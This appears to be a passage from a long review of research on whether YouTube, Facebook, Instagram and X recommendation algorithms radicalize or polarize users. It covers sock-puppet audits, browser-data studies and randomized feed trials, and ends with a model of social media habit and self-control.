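Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The account then opened the YouTube home page, and later followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 videos, as autoplay would.

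To score a video, the researchers found people who had posted it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who posted a video follow 90 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the video scores 0.8.

The home page matched the puppets' politics fairly closely. The top suggestion was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. As the puppets followed the trail, the videos on their own side became only slightly more extreme, with the average slant going from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones. The three more moderate groups showed no such progression. However, the very-right puppets were receiving 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail.

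The most worrying result concerns channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36% of the puppets encountered at least one such channel. Small rates add up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, a third of viewers would encounter one. However, the list was broad and included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalist and QAnon ones.

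These results fit the conclusion of *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". They don't establish how many people take those pathways, because people can stop watching, unlike sock puppets that watch whatever comes next.

### The 2019 changes and the records from before them

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, report that the company claimed a 50% fall in watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation, and a 70% fall in watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations", a term it did not fully explain. They note that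 nobody had independently checked either figure against people's behaviour.

If the changes worked, later audits tested a safer system than the one Tufekci used. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old version, so the best evidence about it is browser data recorded at the time.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used such records for 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, mostly from before the changes. The data showed what people watched but not what YouTube recommended, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the recommender's influence.

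The researchers first checked which page each person had visited just before a far-right video. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, compared with 40% for left-leaning videos and 38% for right-leaning ones. Another 8% of far-right views came from the YouTube home page, which also carries recommendations, so recommendations could plausibly explain 44%. The true figure could be higher, because the method can miss videos that YouTube suggested in a background tab. Links from other websites accounted for 41% of far-right views.

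Next they looked at viewing sessions. If each recommendation goes a little further than the last, far-right videos should be most common near the end of long sessions. In sessions of at least 20 videos, these videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so most were too short for recommendations to lead viewers gradually toward more extreme videos.

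A slower drift over months would not show up in this test, but the size of the far-right audience gave little sign of one. People who mainly watched far-right news made up about 0.05% of users, and their number declined slightly after a peak in late 2016. They were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites outside YouTube.

The rise in the far right's share of all viewing time, from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, fits Tufekci's account better. A small audience was watching more, and the recommender may have contributed to that. Still, the study is good evidence that even the older system was not moving large numbers of ordinary desktop viewers to the far right, though it did not cover phones.

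### What YouTube recommended to real people

Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let Chen and colleagues use a browser extension to record the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used lists compiled by experts to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

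About 15% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of the views of alternative channels and 85% of the views of extremist ones.

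The researchers then defined a "rabbit hole" by adding conditions one at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

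Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions.

The last two conditions can exclude people whom the recommender had already introduced to extremist channels. If someone subscribed to such a channel in 2017 because YouTube recommended it, the study would count them by 2020 as a viewer who seeks out extremist material. Chen and colleagues accept that susceptible people may already have been radicalized before 2019, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

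The study also included 2018 survey answers from 851 of the participants, with a measure of hostile sexism based on questions such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Its model predicts that an otherwise typical person with the lowest score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and one with the highest score for 383 minutes. These attitudes were measured about two years before the recorded viewing, so that viewing can't have caused them, though earlier viewing could have.

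### Bots that copy a person and then stop

A browsing record can't reveal what someone would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers take a real person's record of 120 YouTube videos.
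2. Four bots, all logged in, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same history for each.
3. One bot goes on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three ignore the record and choose from YouTube's recommendations. One always takes the top "up next" suggestion, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the home page.
5. The researchers compare the slant of what the bots watched in the second half.

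user's contribution = slant of the person's own videos − slant of the recommended videos

If the user's later videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.08, the user's contribution is the difference, 0.12. If the rabbit-hole claim were right, this number would be negative for right-wing viewers, because the recommendations would be more extreme than what people choose for themselves.

The experiment used 125 histories, 93 of them from far-right viewers, who are too rare to appear in useful numbers in an ordinary sample. It took place in early 2023, with records from October 2021 to December 2022. In a regression that also took account of the mix of videos in each history, the baseline gap was positive for all three kinds of recommendation:

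| How the bot chose | Estimated gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top "up next" suggestion | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 |
| Random home page video | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 |

The slant of videos has a standard deviation of 0.08 on this scale, so the home page gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos in the first half. For people with centrist histories, the bots differed little and all stayed close to neutral. The gap also did not change noticeably over the 60 videos. This is direct evidence against the idea that autoplay leads a typical viewer to the extremes, at least in 2023.

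The method is less able to separate the user's influence from the algorithm's for people who are already partisan. The real person's 60 videos probably included some that YouTube had recommended, so the gap doesn't measure what they would watch with no recommender. And if a home page shows 14 ordinary videos and one extreme one, a person who always clicks on the extreme one will look much more partisan than a bot that picks at random, and the method attributes the whole difference to the person. That is reasonable for testing whether YouTube pushes people, but it leaves out YouTube's role in making the extreme video easy to find.

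Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how fast recommendations adjust when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The home page became neutral on average in about the same time, but a small share of its suggestions still came from the far right after 90 videos. When bots had first watched 120 far-right viewer's videos instead of 30, the home page took longer to change, but the sidebar didn't.

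Someone who loses interest in far-right videos would therefore soon stop seeing them in the sidebar, but might still see a few on the home page. The bots packed several months of viewing into two or three days, so the timing could differ for real users.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues measured changes in people's views, which none of these studies did. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In their first three experiments, people answered a survey, returned about a week later, and watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four more videos on the same issue, and they picked one. They could watch up to five videos in all, and watched for 23 minutes on average.

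Liberal and conservative participants always began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from either side. For some participants, chosen at random, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, two suggestions took that side and two took the opposite side. Everyone then answered questions about the policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

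The slanted suggestions lowered the liberal share of the videos that conservatives chose to watch by 12 percentage points, and raised the liberal share among liberals by 6 points.

Opinions moved much less, and most of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the upper end of the 95% interval was no higher than 0.04, equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

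The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage and recruited people through the polling company YouGov. The slanted suggestions made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect was significant in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with people from an online work site. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 on the minimum wage is far from radicalization, but the exceptions are a reason not to say that the suggestions had no effect, and the true effect could be somewhat larger than the estimated 0.05.

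The surveys were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. When the recommendations were slanted, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one.

Liu and colleagues found that real YouTube recommendations on these issues did not get more extreme from one video to the next, so their first three experiments tested the effects of a filter bubble. A fourth, with 1,032 people, tested the effects of an artificial rabbit hole. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

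One objection to these experiments is that 23 minutes is too short to radicalize anyone. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments are often much shorter. The median exposure was 101 seconds in the studies they reviewed from one leading journal, and many such studies find effects. This is a good reason to think 23 minutes is long enough to change something, but Tufekci's claim is about the combined effect of many sessions. Suppose each session moves a person by 0.01, which these experiments would probably miss. After 50 sessions, that person would have moved halfway across the scale if the changes lasted and added up, but hardly at all if each change faded within a few days. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. According to the 2023 draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, the researchers surveyed participants again about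 a week after the viewing in two of the experiments, but did not analyse the responses because they had found no substantial effects immediately afterwards.

The choice of issues also limits how far the result applies. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are closer to what worried Tufekci. Most people already have a view about gun control, while a viewer may know nothing about a conspiracy theory until a video introduces it.

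### Effects too rare to move an average

Radicalization could also be real but rare. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 1% of viewers by 0.5, half the opinion scale, and did nothing to the rest. The average would change by only 0.005, far less than Liu and colleagues could detect. They looked for larger effects in groups defined by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but susceptible people may not share any of these traits. If 0.6% of people do most of the extremist viewing, as in Chen and colleagues' data, even the largest of the experiments would have included only about 16 such people.

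A small percentage of YouTube's audience is still a lot of people. In Chen and colleagues' study, 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel through a rabbit hole in about five months. If that rate held for YouTube's more than 250 million active users in the United States, 2.5 million Americans would have done the same. This is a rough extrapolation. Most people who come across one such video probably move on.

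For people who already watch these channels, the recommender mostly offers more of the same. In Chen and colleagues' data, 41% of the suggestions beside extremist videos were for other extremist videos, and 48% of those beside alternative videos were for other alternative videos. Suggestions for either kind were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary videos. YouTube could change its recommender further to suggest fewer of these videos, but nearly half of the visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, through search engines, social media and other sites.

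## Experiments that altered feeds and measured political attitudes

Liu and colleagues measured opinions after about 23 minutes on an imitation of YouTube. Other researchers have changed the feeds people use every day, for a week to several months, and then asked about their political attitudes. These trials are the most direct tests of whether ranking affects those attitudes. Most found no effect, and a few found small ones.

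### Facebook and Instagram in date order

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of trials with academics around the 2020 American presidential election. One was the trial in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content. Another replaced the engagement-based feed with a chronological one, as Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the policy school at Guess's university. From 24 September to 23 December, a random sample on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the comparison group kept the usual feed.

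People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. Facebook's chronological feed contained about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the usual feed, yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes. The Facebook trial was about as large as the one by Nyhan and colleagues, which ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, so it can probably rule out effects of roughly that size too, but not smaller ones.

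The chronological group also saw fewer posts because they used the platforms less. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of seeing a different mix of posts and seeing fewer of them. If these changes had opposite effects, those effects could have partly cancelled out.

A companion trial removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change, but they knew less about the news. The trial could therefore detect an effect on knowledge, and removing reshares took away news that people had been learning from along with the unreliable news.

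### The emergency measures of 2020

During the chronological-feed trial, Meta changed the usual Facebook feed, which the comparison group was using. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

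Bagchi and colleagues estimate from a separate Meta dataset of links that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the system changed during the experiment.

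By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for about half of the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. In the trial, the usual feed's share of such content was 59% of the chronological feed's share. If the measures had lowered the usual feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been 78% of the chronological feed's share without them (0.59 ÷ 0.76). This may overcorrect, because the measures could have affected only about the last seven of the trial's 13 weeks. It may also undercorrect, because a surge in election falsehoods could have hidden part of their effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

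The criticism is less damaging to the null result on attitudes. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the usual feed, they widened the difference between the two groups' exposure to it, and the groups' attitudes still did not differ detectably. But the measures may also have changed other parts of the feed, such as the amount of partisan news, and the trial can't show how an ordinary 2020 feed would have compared.

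### Removing untrustworthy sources and political advertisements

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested the effect of unreliable content more directly. They studied nearly 16,000 users for three months around the election and, for half of them, removed posts from their feeds if the source had repeatedly published misinformation. In the University of Technology Sydney article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher at the university reports that exposure in the targeted feeds fell by about 70%. The removal did not detectably change any of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, which included belief in false claims, polarization and trust in the media.

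The trial removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from feeds that the emergency measures had already cleaned. It also counted sources as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged them at least twice. Researchers have estimated that misleading content about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers did not flag had 46 times the total impact of the content they flagged. The trial is therefore good evidence about removing repeatedly flagged sources, but much weaker evidence about misinformation in general.

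*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes a trial that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The trial included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements also had no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at a party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the trial may have removed little persuasive material.

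Meta's involvement made these trials possible, but it also gave the company some control over the evidence. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". UTS reports that 12 of the 30 people who wrote the study of untrustworthy sources were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

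### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

The Meta trials selected posts by their date, their source or how they had spread. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025, instead selected posts by their content. They reranked feeds on X with a browser extension, so they did not need the company's cooperation.

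A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The trial took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days for each person. The feeds stayed as they were for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension did one of two things:

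- In an experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group.
- In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

After the week of treatment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their comparison group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result alone is barely distinguishable from zero, but together they are more convincing because feelings moved in opposite directions in two separate experiments, as the researchers had predicted.

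In short surveys inside the feed, the effects on warmth were slightly larger, and anger fell or rose by about 5 points out of 100. Only the difference in warmth was still significant in the survey after the trial, and nobody measured whether it lasted another month. Piccardi and colleagues say the changes are equivalent to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. That comparison is useful for judging the size of the changes, but unlike the long-term rise, they may not have persisted.

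The second experiment had a slightly larger effect than the first, which is hard to explain because it raised exposure to hostile posts by only 23%, while the first cut it by 91%. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the second effect should have been about a quarter of the first. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they attacked the other side. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true effects could differ severalfold.

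This trial may have found an effect when Nyhan and colleagues did not because it removed a larger number of hostile posts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile, so the first experiment removed about 15 a day. Nyhan and colleagues' trial removed only a few political posts a day, many of which were probably not hostile. Another possible reason is that politics made up 32% of what people saw on X, a much larger share than on Facebook. The results also may not conflict. An effect of 2.11 degrees is about 0.1 SD if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and Nyhan and colleagues' trial couldn't rule out an effect that small.

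### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own feed algorithm. They recruited American users in July 2023. About 76% said they already used the engagement-based For You feed, which is the default, and 24% said they used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

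This amounts to two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, it measures the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, it measures the effect of switching it off. Effects are in SD, with 95% intervals for the main results:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
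| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
| All these political views combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
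| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's political views more conservative, and switching it off did not move them back. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or the gap between their feelings about the two parties.

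The combined index is the strongest result because testing one index instead of many separate questions reduces the risk of finding an effect by chance. The estimates include everyone assigned to a feed, whether or not they stuck to it, though about 85% reported sticking to it always or most of the time.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from both feeds of several hundred participants to find out what the algorithm changed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, while liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because far more of the participants were Democrats than Republicans.

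The shift in views seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. These groups may have been more receptive to the conservative posts that the algorithm promoted. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might move people in opposite directions and leave the average view unchanged.

### Why switching off may not undo switching on

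Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm changing whom people follow. They examined the follows of 2,387 participants. Among the 556 who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD), and especially conservative activists (by 0.18 SD). Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow anyone.

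A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm can still influence what people see after they turn it off if it changed which accounts they follow. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the researchers collected the chronological feed they would have seen at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The margin of error is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

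Suppose conservative accounts write 15 of every 100 posts in someone's chronological feed. The person turns on the algorithm, which directly adds 3 such posts, and over the following weeks they follow new accounts that add another 9. Their feed now has 27. If they turn the algorithm off, they lose the 3 posts it was adding but keep the 9 from their new follows:

- Switching on: 15 → 27, a change of +12.
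- Switching off: 27 → 24, a change of −3.

A trial that only switched the algorithm off would observe the change of 3 and miss most of the algorithm's effect.

This would explain the null result in the Meta chronological-feed trial, whose participants had mostly been using engagement-based feeds for years. The friends, pages and groups they had added in that time stayed in their feeds when the order changed. The trial is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months has little effect on people's attitudes, but weak evidence about what effect the algorithm had already had.

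But the X result doesn't establish that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier effect that the trial missed. Facebook's feed in 2020 relied heavily on posts from friends, whom people mostly know from elsewhere, and it may not have favoured one side as X's did in 2023. Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for the explanation, since leaving also stops them seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization, though deactivation also changes much else, including how people spend their time.

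People who choose the chronological feed may also respond differently. In this study they were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but reweighting can't account for unmeasured traits, such as how much someone wants to control what they see. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the two effects are about 0.14 SD away from being equal and opposite, nearly three times the standard error estimated from the published margins of error.

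The result for switching the algorithm on still depends on only 1,206 people, about half of whom switched, and its interval extends down to 0.04 SD. A larger trial of new users would be a better test, because they would not already follow accounts the algorithm had suggested and would not have chosen their own feed. Researchers could start half of them on each feed, then move everyone to the chronological feed and see whether any difference in views remained.

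### Five other ways to rank a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to engagement-based ranking, none of them a chronological feed, on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 American election. The team chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of its own. A browser extension applied one of the five to each treated participant's feeds, and a comparison group kept the platforms' ordinary ranking.

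The study covers 9,386 people. The effects on time are in minutes per day:

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization (SD) | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
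| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, but only those for Add News and for the ranker that moved toxic posts down are statistically significant. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. This narrowing is just short of statistical significance, with a 95% interval from a 3.0-degree reduction to a 0.1-degree increase.

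The average effect on polarization is also less certain than its significance suggests, because Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes and this result would not survive a strict correction for that many tests. They found stronger statistical evidence that people's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of this decline, perhaps by displacing posts that people valued. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

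Overall, the altered feeds reduced time spent on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by 11%, but increased it on X by 11%. If X's ranking already maximized time spent there, no change to it should have increased that time. X may be optimizing for replies or other actions instead, or its predictions may be poor for some users. Either way, the result is evidence that making a feed less divisive doesn't always reduce engagement.

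High dropout and a short treatment period make the study's results harder to interpret. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates in the treated and comparison groups, which makes the comparison fairer, but those who stayed may be unusual. By the final survey, participants had used the new rankings for only about three to four months.

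The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Most social media use happens on phones, where participants' feeds stayed the same. The rankers might therefore have larger effects if the platforms adopted them everywhere.

### Comparing the trials

The table below brings these trials together.

| Trial | Change to the feed | Participants and duration | Effect on attitudes |
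|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, three months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts | Facebook users, three months | None detected, but news knowledge fell |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less like-minded content | 23,377 on Facebook, three months | None detected; effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
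| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | No known untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 on Facebook and Instagram, three months | None detected |
| *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, six weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 on X, one week | Other party rated 2.11 degrees warmer |
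| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 on X, one week | Other party rated 2.48 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 on X, seven weeks | Political views 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 on X, seven weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankers | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit, about six months | 0.027 SD less polarization |

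The trials that found no effect mostly removed something from the feeds of people who had used the platform for years. They also ran on Facebook and Instagram, where politics is a small part of what most people see, during an election that already dominated the news. The trials that found effects either targeted hostile or constructive content directly or switched on an algorithm that people had not been using. Their effects were about 0.1 SD or smaller, so the disagreement is mostly over whether feeds have a small effect or no detectable effect. None of the trials found the large change in attitudes that the strongest claims about algorithms would predict.

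### What these trials could miss

All the participants already had political opinions when the trials began, and most had used social media for years, so the trials can't measure how ranking influenced those opinions as they formed. If a feed has most of its effect in someone's first year on a platform, or in adolescence, changing it for three months at age 50, the average age in Gauthier and colleagues' trial, would reveal very little.

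The trials also don't capture how ranking changes what people post, as Milli and colleagues note about Guess and colleagues' trial. Stray and colleagues argue that their rankers would reduce polarization more if everyone had them, because journalists and politicians would adapt to what the rankers promoted. That is plausible, but people might also learn to write partisan posts that a language model misclassifies as constructive.

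As in the YouTube experiments, the trial could have missed large effects in a small group. Exposure to untrustworthy sources was very uneven in 2020. UTS reports that such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users saw from pages and groups. If the trial's participants matched the whole population, only about 400 of the 16,000 would have belonged to this group. Comparing 200 treated people with 200 others gives a margin of error of about ±0.2 SD, too wide to rule out an effect larger than any in the table. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but that estimate was less precise.

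The platforms have also changed. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate the 2020 trials, because Instagram, for example, became much more algorithmic in 2021 under pressure from TikTok. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so researchers there can no longer remove untrustworthy sources as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues did. The 2023 results from X are equally specific to their time and to the platform's owner.

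### When a small shift could change an election

Whether a shift of 0.1 SD matters politically depends on how many people it affects and whether they all move in the same direction. Suppose voters' leanings follow a bell curve, with exactly half on each side of the line between two candidates. A feed then moves its users 0.12 SD to the right, the effect on political views that Gauthier and colleagues found. Among those users, the share to the right of the line rises from 50% to 54.8%. If one voter in five uses the feed,

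change in the right-wing candidate's vote share = 0.2 × 4.8 ≈ 1 percentage point

That turns a tie into a 51% to 49% win, and it would reverse a one-point defeat but not a five-point one.

This calculation assumes that votes shift as much as views do, which probably greatly overstates the effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people's priorities and opinions changed but their partisanship did not. If only a tenth of the shift carried over into votes, the margin would change by about 0.2 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. The fall in affective polarization that Stray and colleagues measured favours neither party, so even if every voter experienced it, we would have no particular reason to expect a different winner.

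## Time, habit and well-being

The feed trials measured political attitudes, but platforms train their ranking systems to increase the time people spend and how active they are. Any influence recommender systems have on people should be easiest to find in those two measures. But long hours on an app are weak evidence of influence. Someone may spend two hours a day on Instagram because they enjoy it, find it hard to stop, or have friends there.

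### Habit and temptation

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want more of it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more of it in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. This is an economic definition rather than a clinical one. The main American diagnostic manual recognizes gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

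In their model, a person carries a stock of habit, s, which depends on past use:

s(next period) = ρ(s + x)

Here x is use in the current period and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over. If ρ is 0.5 and someone uses an app for 100 minutes every period, the stock grows from 0 to 50, then 75, then 87.5, and levels off at 100. A larger stock makes each further minute more appealing.

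Temptation is a separate term in the model. When planning ahead, a person values x minutes of use at u(x). When the time comes, they act as if those minutes were worth u(x) + γx, where γ measures the strength of the temptation. If γ is zero, they do what they planned.

Habit can make people worse off when it combines with temptation, because giving in to the temptation to use an app today also strengthens the wish to use it tomorrow. Habit alone isn't necessarily harmful, since a person can be glad to have a habit of reading the news.

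### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both forces in an experiment with about 1,900 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three, which is consistent with habit formation.

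The researchers had announced the payments three weeks before they began. Someone who planned ahead would have started cutting back at once to make the paid weeks easier. Participants correctly predicted that their lower use would persist, but they cut back early by only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who act on that knowledge.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants, chosen independently of the payments, a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people with no self-control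 problem would have little reason to do.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment measured a reduction of 22 minutes, and the rest comes from the model. A simplified version of the reasoning is that temptation adds 22 minutes directly, and each extra minute of regular use makes people want about another 0.54 of a minute:

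22 + 12 + 6 + … = 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48

(The 0.54 is chosen here to reproduce the published answer.)

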